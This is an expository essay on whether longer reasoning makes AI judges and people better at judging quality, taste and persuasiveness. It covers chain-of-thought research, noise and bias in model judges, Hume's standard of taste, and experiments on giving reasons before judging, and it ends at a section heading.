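# Does longer thinking correct judgments of quality, taste and persuasiveness?

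## Factual errors, evaluative errors and what longer thinking can change

Test-time reasoning is the computation that an artificial intelligence (AI) model does before it answers a question, usually by writing out intermediate steps. It makes language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much better at mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. Whether it also improves judgments of quality is less clear. Nobody can look up which of two short stories is better. A judge who thinks about them for longer may recognize the better one's merits, or may only become more confident in a first impression and find better arguments for it. The same doubt applies to people, who reread, list reasons and sleep on a decision hoping to judge better.

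Yagubyan (2026) notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that developers now use models as judges to rank the outputs of other models, train new ones and fill public leaderboards. If longer reasoning corrects poor taste, developers can improve a poor judge by giving it more computation. Otherwise, more computation could make its poor verdicts more consistent and harder to dispute.

### How a model thinks for longer

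A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. When a model writes out steps before its answer, the answer therefore depends on those steps. The steps are called a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. At first, users got them by adding an instruction such as "think step by step". A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, in which it often checks its work and changes its approach. Its thinking budget is the amount of reasoning, in tokens or effort levels, that it may or must use.

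Writing a longer chain of reasoning is only one way to use computation. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes three others: generating many separate answers to one question, searching through a tree of partial solutions, and revising an answer using feedback. Generating many answers requires a method for choosing one. Majority voting selects the most common answer. Best-of-N selects the answer that a scorer rates highest, but for most tasks no perfect scorer exists.

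The scorer is often a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to score outputs, either directly or after writing out reasons. Xia and colleagues note that learned reward models can favour superficial features such as length or formatting. An AI judge is a language model asked to score pieces of work one at a time (pointwise judging) or to choose between two (pairwise judging). Longer thinking can therefore happen in the model that writes the story and in the model that marks it.

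### Where chain of thought helped

The best-known survey of where written reasoning helps is *To CoT or not to CoT?* by Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024). They started with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering on the same model and dataset, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. They did not count that small difference as a win for chain of thought, because the longer answers used more computation.

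Their own tests, on 20 datasets and 14 models, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. To find out why, they had models write a formal plan for each problem, such as a short computer program, and then compared different ways of carrying it out. Having a plan explained little of the gain. Most of it came from working through the steps and keeping track of intermediate results, which ordinary software given the same plan usually did better than the model. If this is right, chain of thought helps mainly by letting a model write out its calculations, and judging a story involves very little calculation.

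The survey includes little evidence on judgments of quality. Two papers on essay scoring showed no gain, while one on rating dialogues showed a large gain on a private dataset. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the survey left out models trained to reason. Mathematical work has advanced a great deal since then. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checked proof.

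Longer thinking seems to help less consistently outside mathematics. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 domains, many made up of simple factual or general-knowledge questions, in which thinking brings little or no benefit. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on tests of understanding what other people believe and want. The reasoning models did clearly better on one test but did worse in every pairing on another. On some tasks, performance falls as reasoning gets longer, which researchers call inverse scaling. Overthinking is reasoning past the point where it helps, so that it wastes effort or turns a right answer into a wrong one.

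### Errors of fact and errors of value

A factual error is a wrong belief about how things are, and a proof, measurement or record could expose it. For example, a teacher might take a mark off a history essay for saying that Constantinople fell in 1453, because the teacher thinks it fell in 1543. The teacher could correct this error by checking any encyclopedia.

An evaluative error is a wrong judgment of how good something is, made by someone who has the descriptive facts right but values or weights the wrong things. Suppose an editor is choosing between two stories. One has plain sentences and a character whose last decision is surprising at first but seems inevitable on reflection. The other has a striking metaphor in every line and no character anyone could describe. The editor can report all of this accurately and still buys the second story because they value ornament above everything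 else, so looking up more facts would not change the decision.

Many real cases involve both factual and evaluative errors. Suppose a prize juror rejects a novel as a copy of a more famous book, when the novel actually came out first. The juror also thinks a borrowed plot ruins any novel, whatever the writer has made of it. Checking the publication dates would remove the objection to this novel, but the juror would be just as unfair to the next one with a borrowed plot.

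Judgments of persuasiveness are hard to classify as factual or evaluative, because a judge asked which of two speeches is "more persuasive" may be answering either of two questions. One is how many listeners each speech will win over, which is a factual question that an experiment can answer. The other is how well each speech argues, which is an evaluation.

### What could make a verdict of taste wrong

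Calling a verdict of taste an error assumes a standard of taste. David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* sets out, and then answers, an old argument that no such standard exists. A feeling of pleasure, unlike a belief, has nothing in the world to match, so Hume's sceptic concludes that "All sentiment is right; because sentiment has a reference to nothing beyond itself". On this view, the editor who prefers the ornate story has made no mistake, and longer thinking can change the editor's judgment but can't improve it.

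Hume replied that nobody really believes this when the difference is large. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, equal to Milton would seem as absurd as someone who said a molehill was as high as Tenerife. He argued that certain qualities in works are naturally suited to please, and that people miss them because of some defect in themselves. He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

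The key establishes only a fact about the wine, that it contained leather and iron. Hume also needs to show that a trace of leather makes wine worse. For that he turned to the joint verdict of good critics, people with sound sense and delicate perception who have practised, compared many works and freed themselves of prejudice.

He thought deliberation would help such people. On a first reading, he wrote, a "flutter or hurry of thought" hides how the parts of a work fit together, so a critic should read an important work more than once. He also thought critics need reason to keep their prejudices in check and to judge whether a work suits its purpose. But two of his requirements, practice and comparison, come mostly from exposure to other works, so a critic who has read very few poems can't make up for it by spending longer on one poem.

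Hume also held that many differences of taste involve no error. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought no standard could decide between such preferences. On his account, a difference of taste involves evaluative error only when it comes from a defect rather than from temperament, age or country.

An experimenter needs something to measure, and there are four standards to choose from.

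Expert agreement is the closest to Hume's standard, but experts share schools and fashions, and someone has to decide who the experts are. Ordinary readers' preferences cost less to collect in quantity, but these readers will reward florid writing, which Hume thought pleases at first and soon becomes tiresome. People within each group also disagree with one another. Yagubyan cites earlier work in which human raters of machine-written text reached agreement scores of 0.3 to 0.6 on subjective tasks, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

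Another standard is the judge's own later satisfaction, such as whether a person who chose a poster is still glad of it a month later. But people get used to what they have chosen, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an AI judge. Judgments can also be tested for consistency, which requires no outside answer. If a judge prefers whichever of two essays comes first, its verdict is wrong in one of the two orders, unless the essays are equally good. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compare pairs of answers 50 times each, and the answer shown first won most of the trials on 21 of 29 questions.

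The sceptic can accept both consistency and later satisfaction as tests, since they compare a judge's verdicts only with that judge's own verdicts and feelings. But passing a consistency test is weak evidence of good taste, because the editor who buys ornate writing every time would pass.

### Two essays, two weights and some noise

An arithmetic example shows how more thinking can help one judge and harm another. Suppose an essay's quality depends only on originality and clarity, with correct weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Essay A scores 9 on originality and 5 on clarity, while Essay B scores 5 and 8.

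With the correct weights, A is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8 and B is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9, so A is better by 1.9 points. A judge who reverses the weights gets 6.2 for A and 7.1 for B, and prefers B by 0.9. The two judges agree on every score and differ only in the weights they use.

The example can also include noise, which is error that varies between attempts and averages out. Bias is error in the same direction each time, and here it comes from the reversed weights. Suppose each reading of the pair shifts the gap a judge perceives by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The chance that a judge chooses the essay its weights favour is then the chance that a standard normal variable falls below the gap divided by the standard deviation. For the judge with reversed weights, that ratio is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, which gives a chance of about 73%.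 Averaging nine independent readings divides the standard deviation by three, to 0.5, which raises the ratio to 1.8 and the chance to 96%.

| Weights (originality, clarity) | Gap without noise | Picks A after one reading | Picks A after averaging nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 (correct) | A ahead by 1.9 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3, 0.7 (reversed) | B ahead by 0.9 | 27% | 4% |

With the extra readings, the judge with good weights is almost always right. The other judge was right 27% of the time by luck, and the extra readings make such lucky verdicts rarer. The judgment distribution is the probability of each possible verdict, here 27% for A and 73% for B before the extra readings. Someone who sees only the most likely verdict sees "B" before and after the extra readings, and can't tell that the distribution has changed.

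The same is true of votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that if each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows, approaching certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the proof and its many later revisions. With 25 independent votes, the majority is right about 85% of the time if each vote is 60% likely to be right, but only about 15% of the time if each is 40% likely to be right.

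Independence is a strong assumption, since voters who share evidence or habits of mind tend to be wrong on the same items. A standard correction counts *n* votes with average correlation ρ as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, the 25 votes count as about three. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges and found that they counted as 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

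*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Rerunning the model hardly changed its success rate on a given problem, and the attempts behaved almost like independent draws. Voting therefore stalled, settling on the model's most common answer whether or not it was right. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, but the vote returned the correct answer for only 45%, with little change after about 64 attempts. Even that 45% owed much to wrong answers being spread across many values, which let a correct answer win with under half the votes. In a choice between two essays, all the wrong votes go to the same essay, so the better one needs more than half the votes to win.

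### Noise and bias in actual AI judges

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) measures the two kinds of error directly. Models scored their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, and the paper counts how often a wrong solution scored higher than a right one. If that happens with probability *p* for a given pair, the paper splits the error into a squared bias of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to *p*. By this measure, the judge with reversed weights starts with a squared bias of 0.53 and a variance of 0.20. After nine readings, its verdict is much steadier but wrong more often, with a squared bias of 0.93 and a variance of 0.03.

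Their real judges did better than the imaginary one because their bias fell at first as computation grew. It then levelled off while variance kept shrinking. They estimate by extrapolation that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error. Both models were fairly small (GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B). Every problem had an answer key, so the result applies to taste only by analogy. Scoring solutions side by side gave less bias than scoring each alone, which fits Hume's view that comparison improves judgment, though bias rose again on coding problems with groups of eight.

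Other results also suggest that repeating a judgment mostly brings out the judge's existing leaning. In Yagubyan's test of two OpenAI models, 13.6% of verdicts on average departed from the same judge's majority verdict, and eleven repeats were enough to recover the majority of fifty with 95% probability. Repetition therefore makes verdicts more reliable, but only as a measure of the judge's own settled opinion. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so nearly all its mistakes were systematic and more runs could not remove them. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which separates random noise from fixed offsets between AI judges, found that the noise shrank with more capable models but the offsets did not.

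### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model holds the judge's weights fixed, but deliberation may change them. If *w* is the weight on originality and 1 − *w* the weight on clarity, essay A leads by 7*w* − 3 points, so the judge prefers A when *w* is above about 0.43. A judge who starts at 0.3, thinks again about what essays are for and moves to 0.5 switches from preferring B by 0.9 points to preferring A by 0.5. A judge who moves from 0.3 to 0.2, perhaps because faults of clarity are easier to put into words than originality is, still prefers B, but by 1.6 points instead of 0.9. The arithmetic can't be used to predict which way longer thinking will shift the weights.

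Deliberation can also reveal a factual mistake behind a verdict. Suppose the judge gave A a 5 for clarity after missing the sentence that defines its main term. A careful second reading raises that score to 7. Even with the reversed weights, A now scores 7.6 overall and B scores 7.1. The verdict is now right, but the judge's values have not improved and will affect the next comparison. An experimenter who counted only right verdicts would wrongly record an improvement in taste.

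The literature on juries is fairly favorable to deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that deliberation usually improves judgment by giving each person more to base a judgment on, but adds that groups can also spread misleading evidence or follow bad leaders. It also warns that there may be no fact that makes a judgment of taste correct, in which case jury theorems would not apply.

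Each sentence in a long chain of thought depends on the sentences before it, so an early remark in favour of B can bias everything that follows. Nine paragraphs of reasoning about two essays are therefore not equivalent to nine fresh readings, and may amount to only one.

### Correction, rationalization and amplification

Three things can happen, then, when a judge with a wrong first verdict thinks for longer.

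Correction means moving towards the right verdict by the experiment's standard. It can come from fixing a factual error or from weighing the considerations better, but only better weighing corrects an evaluative error. In the example, correction lowers essay B's share of the judgment distribution from 73%.

Rationalization is producing reasons for a verdict that those reasons did not cause. When this happens, the 73% stays about where it was while the written case for B gets longer. Reading the reasons won't reveal this, because reasons that caused a verdict can look the same as reasons that didn't. An experimenter has to alter the reasons and see whether the verdict changes. There is evidence that both people and models often produce reasons after reaching a verdict.

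Amplification strengthens an existing lean, for example from 73% to 96%. This helps when the lean is right. It can happen without written reasons, as in a vote, or alongside rationalization, when a judge becomes more certain by producing reasons for its initial lean.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to which of these has happened. A judge might lean the right way on 80% of the pairs in a test, with a 60% chance of a right verdict on each, and the wrong way on the other 20%, with a 40% chance. A single verdict per pair would then be right 56% of the time. Taking the majority of 25 independent verdicts would raise this to 71% without correcting any of the wrong leanings, and on the pairs where the judge leans the wrong way, its chance of being right would fall from 40% to 15%. To detect this, an experiment has to follow the same items before and after the extra thinking and report separately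 on those where the judge first leaned the wrong way.

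## Experiments in which people give reasons before they judge

Psychologists have mostly studied thinking about taste by comparing people who write down reasons before giving a verdict with people who give a verdict straight away. The best-known example, a jam tasting in Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), suggested that giving reasons can make people judge worse. Later researchers have tried to work out when that happens.

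### Jams and college courses

Wilson and Schooler had 49 college students taste brands of strawberry jam and rate how much they liked each one. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that there were five jams, and that half the students had to write down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Those students' ratings agreed less with experts' ratings than the ratings of students who had only tasted the jams.

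In a larger study, 243 students chose among college courses. One group analysed the reasons for their feelings about the courses, another rated how much each piece of information about every course influenced them, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of introspection led to choices that agreed less with student evaluations of the courses, which served as the "expert opinion". *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (Thorsteinson and Withrow, 2009) adds that rating every item worsened choices more than giving reasons did, and that the control group remembered more of the important information. *Thinking too much or too little?* (Tordesillas and Chaiken, 1999) repeated the study with changes and again found that students who introspected remembered less of the important information.

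Wilson and Schooler thought the two exercises did harm in different ways. Giving reasons can draw attention to criteria that don't matter much. Going through every attribute shows people that each course has strengths and weaknesses, so they rate the courses closer to the middle and distinguish less between good and bad ones.

The students who disagreed with the experts may not have judged worse. A shopper who prefers a different jam from the experts hasn't obviously lost anything. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and ran a new experiment that judged choices by each person's own later satisfaction.

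### Posters, and how people felt about them weeks later

Forty-three female undergraduates at the University of Virginia each looked at five posters. Two showed paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women had half a page per poster to explain why they liked or disliked it. The experimenter had told them that nobody would collect their notes, and later threw the notes away. The control group filled in a questionnaire about their studies and career plans.

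The women rated the posters in private, and then the experimenter surprised them by offering one to take home. The posters were rolled up with only their blank backs showing, so nobody could see which one a woman took. About 25 days later, a caller who didn't know which group each woman had been in reached 40 of them by phone. The caller asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for.

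| | Control group | Reasons group |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the Monet (1 to 9) | 7.48 | 6.59 |
| Rating of the Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 |
| Ratings of the three humorous posters | 3.76 to 4.00 | 4.83 to 6.17 |
| Took home an art poster | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Later satisfaction (average woman = 0) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Just before choosing, the women who wrote reasons rated the poster they were about to take slightly higher than the control group rated theirs. They were disappointed only later, even though people usually grow fonder of things they have chosen. Wilson and colleagues infer that writing reasons temporarily changed the women's preferences, and that their usual way of looking at pictures returned once the posters were on the wall.

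Among women who took an art poster, those who had written reasons averaged −0.10 in satisfaction, while those in the control group averaged 0.23. Most of the overall gap in satisfaction therefore remains even among women who took art posters. This fits poorly with the idea that regret came from taking the wrong poster, because women who wrote reasons and still took an art poster should then have been as happy as the control group. The callers reached only six women who had written reasons and taken a humorous poster, and they averaged −0.45. These comparisons are weak evidence in either direction, because the groups are small, the women sorted themselves into them, and some who took an art poster may have switched from one painting to the other. The overall difference is more reliable because it comes from random assignment, but it is based on 40 people.

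### How writing reasons can change a verdict

Wilson and colleagues base their explanation on the idea that people often don't know why they like something. Suppose someone sees a Monet and likes it at once. When asked why, they look for reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. They might think that some of the colours aren't very pleasing, and that a haystack is a dull subject. Both thoughts may be sincere, but they are unrepresentative of what the person responded to, because they leave out whatever was hard to put into words. The person then adopts the opinion that these thoughts imply, which is less favourable than the first reaction.

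The women's notes about the posters support several of these steps. On average they gave 1.95 reasons for liking a humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For the art posters the averages were closer, at 1.59 and 1.20. The control group didn't much like the humorous posters, so the reasons probably didn't reflect what normally determines how such women react to them. An assistant coded how favourable each set of reasons was, and this score correlated at 0.93 with the ratings the women gave afterwards.

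That correlation would be just as high if the women had made up their minds first and then written reasons to match. The difference between the two groups is stronger evidence, because they differed only in what they had written about, yet they gave different ratings and chose different posters. Writing reasons therefore affected their judgments, which distinguishes this result from rationalization and from choice blindness, where people defend a choice they never made.

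In the earlier example of the two essays, the same process would change the judge's weights but not the scores. If writing about faults in clarity lowered the weight on originality from the correct 0.7 to 0.4, a judge who had preferred A would prefer B by 0.2 points.

Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) tested a similar idea in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, using a task with a clearer standard than liking. In their first experiment, 72 undergraduates read pairs of short stories and rated how well the stories matched. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk realizes that the hunter wants feathers for his arrows and gives him some, and the hunter promises to leave hawks alone. In a good analogy, a country attacks its small neighbour with badly aimed missiles. The small country offers to sell the attacker computers, and the attacker promises peace. In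 a merely similar story, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who puts them on a bolt and shoots her with it.

People who wrote reasons before rating were worse at telling deep similarities from superficial ones. A bird and a hunter that appear in both stories are easier to describe than a shared chain of causes. In earlier work that Sieck and colleagues cite, 60% of people asked to describe how two analogous stories were alike left out the analogy. They also cite a finding that people who describe a face become worse at recognizing it. Researchers later looked for this effect, among others, in AI models.

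The theory also predicts that giving reasons should help when the features that matter are easy to notice and describe, because writing about them should give them more weight. Sieck and colleagues cite the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, which people solve better when they have to give a reason for each move.

### Advertisements and the length of the Amazon

McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that having to give reasons made people worse at an "intuitive" task but better at an "analytic" one. In the intuitive task, people judged how much others would like certain advertisements. In the analytic task, they estimated facts that few people know exactly, such as the length of the Amazon. One group just answered, while the other had to give reasons. Hogarth describes both tasks in *Deciding analytically or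 trusting your intuition?* (2002).

This makes some simple explanations of the jam study less likely. If writing reasons had only tired people or distracted them from the jam, it should also have hurt their estimates of facts. If taking more care helped in general, it would have improved both the jam ratings and the estimates.

Hogarth explains the difference by where people's first answers come from and how hard they are to improve. A person's own reaction to an advertisement is a reasonable guide to other people's reactions, unless that person has unusual tastes. Improving on it by analysis is difficult because it requires working out which features make people like an advertisement, measuring them and combining them correctly. A first guess at the length of a river, however, may come from whatever distance the person last had in mind, and simple reasoning can correct it. For example, anyone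 who remembers that the Amazon rises in the Andes and crosses the continent to the Atlantic can reject a guess of 1,000 kilometres.

As Hogarth describes it, though, the advertising task was also about facts, because it asked people to predict other people's tastes, and a researcher can check such a prediction by asking those people. Someone might find an advertisement vulgar and still correctly predict that most viewers will love it. People who relied on their own taste would do well or badly depending on how common it was, regardless of how good it was. Lower scores in the reasons group therefore show that people became worse at predicting a common reaction, but not whether their own taste got worse. The jams and posters are better evidence on that question. Judgments of persuasiveness are ambiguous in the same way, since they can be a person's own reaction or a prediction of other people's.

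Thorsteinson and Withrow cite an even clearer case of reasons harming a judgment of fact rather than taste. In a 1999 experiment by Halberstadt and Levine, people predicted the winners of college basketball games, and those who thought about reasons did worse than those who went with their gut. Some evaluations should be quite safe to reason about, however. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. People can probably explain correctly why they like one, because there are few plausible reasons to.

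These results best fit a division based on whether people can put the grounds for a judgment into words. They often can't when judging art and writing, which is why the experiments matter for those judgments. But McMackin and Slovic had only one task of each kind, and advertisements differ from river lengths in many ways, so their result can't establish which difference reversed the effect of giving reasons.

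Hogarth generalised his explanation into a scheme that compares the bias in people's intuitions with the difficulty of analysing the task. He predicts that deliberation will be more accurate when intuition is badly biased and analysis is fairly easy, as when a ruler corrects an optical illusion. Intuition should do better when it has little bias and analysis is hard. He makes no prediction for cases where intuition is badly biased and analysis is also hard, which is the position of an editor with poor taste choosing between two stories. Hogarth also says that nobody had yet tested the whole scheme.

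He cites evidence that structured reasoning can help even with personal choices. In a 1999 study by Kmett, Arkes and Jones, high-school students who used a decision aid that made them state their reasons were more satisfied with their choice of college than students without one. Forecasters also tend to do better when they split a question into parts, judge each part and combine the answers by a rule. One possible explanation is that an aid or a rule, unlike the free writing students do about jam, keeps people from giving a consideration weight merely because it came to mind.

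### Why experts seem less affected

Wilson and colleagues also asked most of the women how many art courses they had taken. Giving reasons had a large effect on women who had taken fewer courses. Their average rating of the art posters was 7.39 in the control group and 5.56 in the reasons group, and their average rating of the humorous posters was 3.63 and 6.08. The effect was smaller among women who had taken more courses, who gave the art posters an average of 6.25 in the control group and 6.50 in the reasons group, and the humorous posters 4.17 and 4.97. Later satisfaction showed a similar pattern. However, only 35 women answered the question about courses, and the difference between the more and less knowledgeable women was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

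The proposed explanation is that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs about a subject, so whichever beliefs come to mind first will roughly agree with the rest. In their notes on the art posters, the more knowledgeable women did give reasons that agreed with one another more often. A 1989 study of political opinions by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn had also found that people who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after analysing their reasons, while people who knew a lot did not.

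This is evidence that experts' opinions are stable, not that they are right. The editor who values ornament above everything else may have elaborate and consistent beliefs about prose, and could write reasons for hours without changing a single verdict. Knowledge keeps experts from abandoning a good judgment for bad reasons, but it could also keep them from correcting a bad judgment when they have good reasons to.

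Hogarth adds that experience improves intuition only when people get accurate and timely feedback. Without it, they can become confident in quite inaccurate responses. Weather forecasters get such feedback the next day, but an editor never learns how a rejected story would have done.

### Experiments that found no effect

Thorsteinson and Withrow thought that listing reasons might harm decisions, but found no significant effect. Their 153 students read 15 pieces of information about each of four apartments, for four seconds each. The best apartment had nine good features and three bad ones, the worst had three good and nine bad, and each had three neutral features. Students then rated the apartments either immediately or after spending four minutes thinking, listing reasons, or doing a distracting memory task.

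On a nine-point scale, the best apartment averaged 7.04 and the worst 4.54. The ratings were similar in all four groups, but each group had fewer than 40 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Thorsteinson and Withrow suggest that giving reasons did no harm because the students only read about the apartments. Someone who visits an apartment forms impressions that are hard to describe, but these students had received every feature in words. The researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result, although it does follow from the theory. If they are right, the experiment provides little evidence about how giving reasons affects people who taste jam or look at a Monet.

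*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports a more precise test on a very different task. In the first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. The correct answer came from a formula that multiplied some of these features, so comparing a bug with ones seen earlier worked better than looking for a simple rule. Hoffmann and colleagues expected having to justify judgments to push people towards rules and make them less accurate.

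Justification did neither. On new bugs, the typical error was 6.2 points for people who had to justify some of their judgments in training and 5.5 for those who did not. The data were about five and a half times as likely if justification made no difference as if it did. A second experiment, with 110 people, used a formula that simply added up the features, so justification should have helped. The typical errors were 6.2 with justification and 5.8 without. Justifying a judgment only made people less confident in it.

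The bug experiments are good evidence that expecting to explain oneself doesn't always change how one thinks. But they don't test whether reasons written beforehand can skew a first reaction, because people justified their judgments afterward, on 20 randomly chosen trials out of 250. They also learned the right answer after every training trial. In the poster study, the women gave their reasons before they judged the posters, and nobody told them which poster was best.

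Evidence is weaker for the bolder claim that people make better complex choices after a few minutes of distraction than after a few minutes of conscious thought. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reported this effect in experiments published in 2004 and 2006, called it "deliberation without attention" and credited it to unconscious thought. Several teams then failed to replicate it. Thorsteinson and Withrow gave 155 students the original descriptions of four cars. Among the distracted students, 57% chose the best car, compared with 49% of those who thought about it, but the difference was not significant. Students who took notes and then thought did best, at 71%. A 2008 meta-analysis by Acker put the average advantage of distraction at a modest 0.25 standard deviations and found that unpublished studies supported the effect less than published ones.

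Newell and Shanks extended this criticism to the wider literature in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They argued that psychologists had credited unconscious processes with far more influence over decisions than the evidence supports. Dijksterhuis and several other researchers disagreed, and some objected that the review was selective.

### How much survives

The evidence doesn't support the general claim that thinking harms choice. The narrower claim that giving reasons can harm judgment is more plausible, because it assumes only that some of what people respond to is hard to put into words, not that they keep weighing options unconsciously while they solve anagrams. It also explains why giving reasons can improve estimates of a river's length but worsen judgments about an advertisement. Still, the evidence for it comes largely from small experiments on American students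 in the 1990s, and Schooler co-wrote the jam, poster and analogy papers. Other researchers produced the results on advertisements and basketball, but those concern predictions rather than taste. It is plausible that giving reasons harms judgments of taste, but there is rather little evidence for it.

These experiments are also weaker evidence about longer thinking than their reputation suggests. The poster study varied what people wrote about, and the writing was brief. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that a longer and deeper analysis might not do the same harm. In another study, though, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Some evidence suggests that the freedom to stop matters. In a 2008 study by Payne and colleagues, people who thought about gambles for as long as they liked chose better than people who had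 to think for a fixed time.

None of these experiments followed people whose first judgment was poor. The poster study didn't measure the women's opinions before they wrote their reasons, and it assumes that people left to themselves usually choose fairly well. It suggests that analysing reasons could help when a first reaction is bad, such as racial prejudice. On the study's theory, that would depend on what is easiest to put into words. A prejudiced person may struggle to find a respectable reason for the prejudice, so writing reasons could weaken it. Writing reasons might not weaken the editor's love of ornate prose, because the editor can quote a striking metaphor from every line, while it takes skill to describe the merit of the plainer story, a final decision that comes to seem inevitable.

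## Asking people to reflect on moral and framed choices

The jam and poster experiments relied on the assumption that people's first reactions were fairly good. Another kind of experiment uses a known distortion instead: two groups answer differently when they face the same choice in different words or after a different example. Neither the wording nor the example should matter, so something irrelevant has influenced the answers, even if nobody can say which answers are right. The experimenter tells some people to think for longer and checks whether the gap between the groups shrinks.

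### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried this with philosophers, whose work involves reflection. Their online questionnaire was taken by 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

The first questions were versions of the trolley problem, a dilemma about killing one person to save five. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead of five. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person in front of the boxcar. Participants rated Switch and one of the other two, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

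Participants then read two risk problems modelled on one by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same programmes by how many people will die. Most people take the sure option when they read about lives saved and gamble when they read about deaths, which psychologists call a framing effect. Each participant saw one problem worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

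Half the participants also received instructions to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first inclination, and by imagining variants of the case and "different ways of describing the case". That last instruction comes close to warning them that the wording could affect their answer. The software blocked any answer for 15 seconds, and participants could then take as long as they liked.

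| Judgment | In one version | In the other |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 when it came first | 4.2 when it came second |
| Gave Push and Switch the same rating | 24% with Switch first | 45% with Push first |
| Gave Drop and Switch the same rating | 46% with Switch first | 70% with Drop first |
| Philosophers who gambled on the first risk problem | 32% with "saved" | 79% with "die" |
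| Other academics who gambled on it | 43% with "saved" | 83% with "die" |

People who got the instructions spent a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma, compared with 49 for everyone else. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman detected no reduction in the effects of order or wording, among philosophers or anyone else. Their power calculations imply a roughly 95% chance of detecting a benefit if reflection had cut the framing gap from about 51 percentage points to 35, so they could have missed a smaller one. The order effect on the trolley ratings would have had to shrink by more than half for them to have the same chance of detecting the change.

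Reflection changed some verdicts. Only 39% of the people who reflected gave their two dilemmas the same rating, compared with 54% of those who did not. Many philosophers would approve of rating the two differently, because they think using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Others reject that principle, known as the Doctrine of the Double Effect, so we can't call the change a correction.

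Choosing differently under the two wordings might have been reasonable if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem as on the first. Instead, people's second answers moved towards what the first wording encouraged.

### Stopped clocks and stolen theorems

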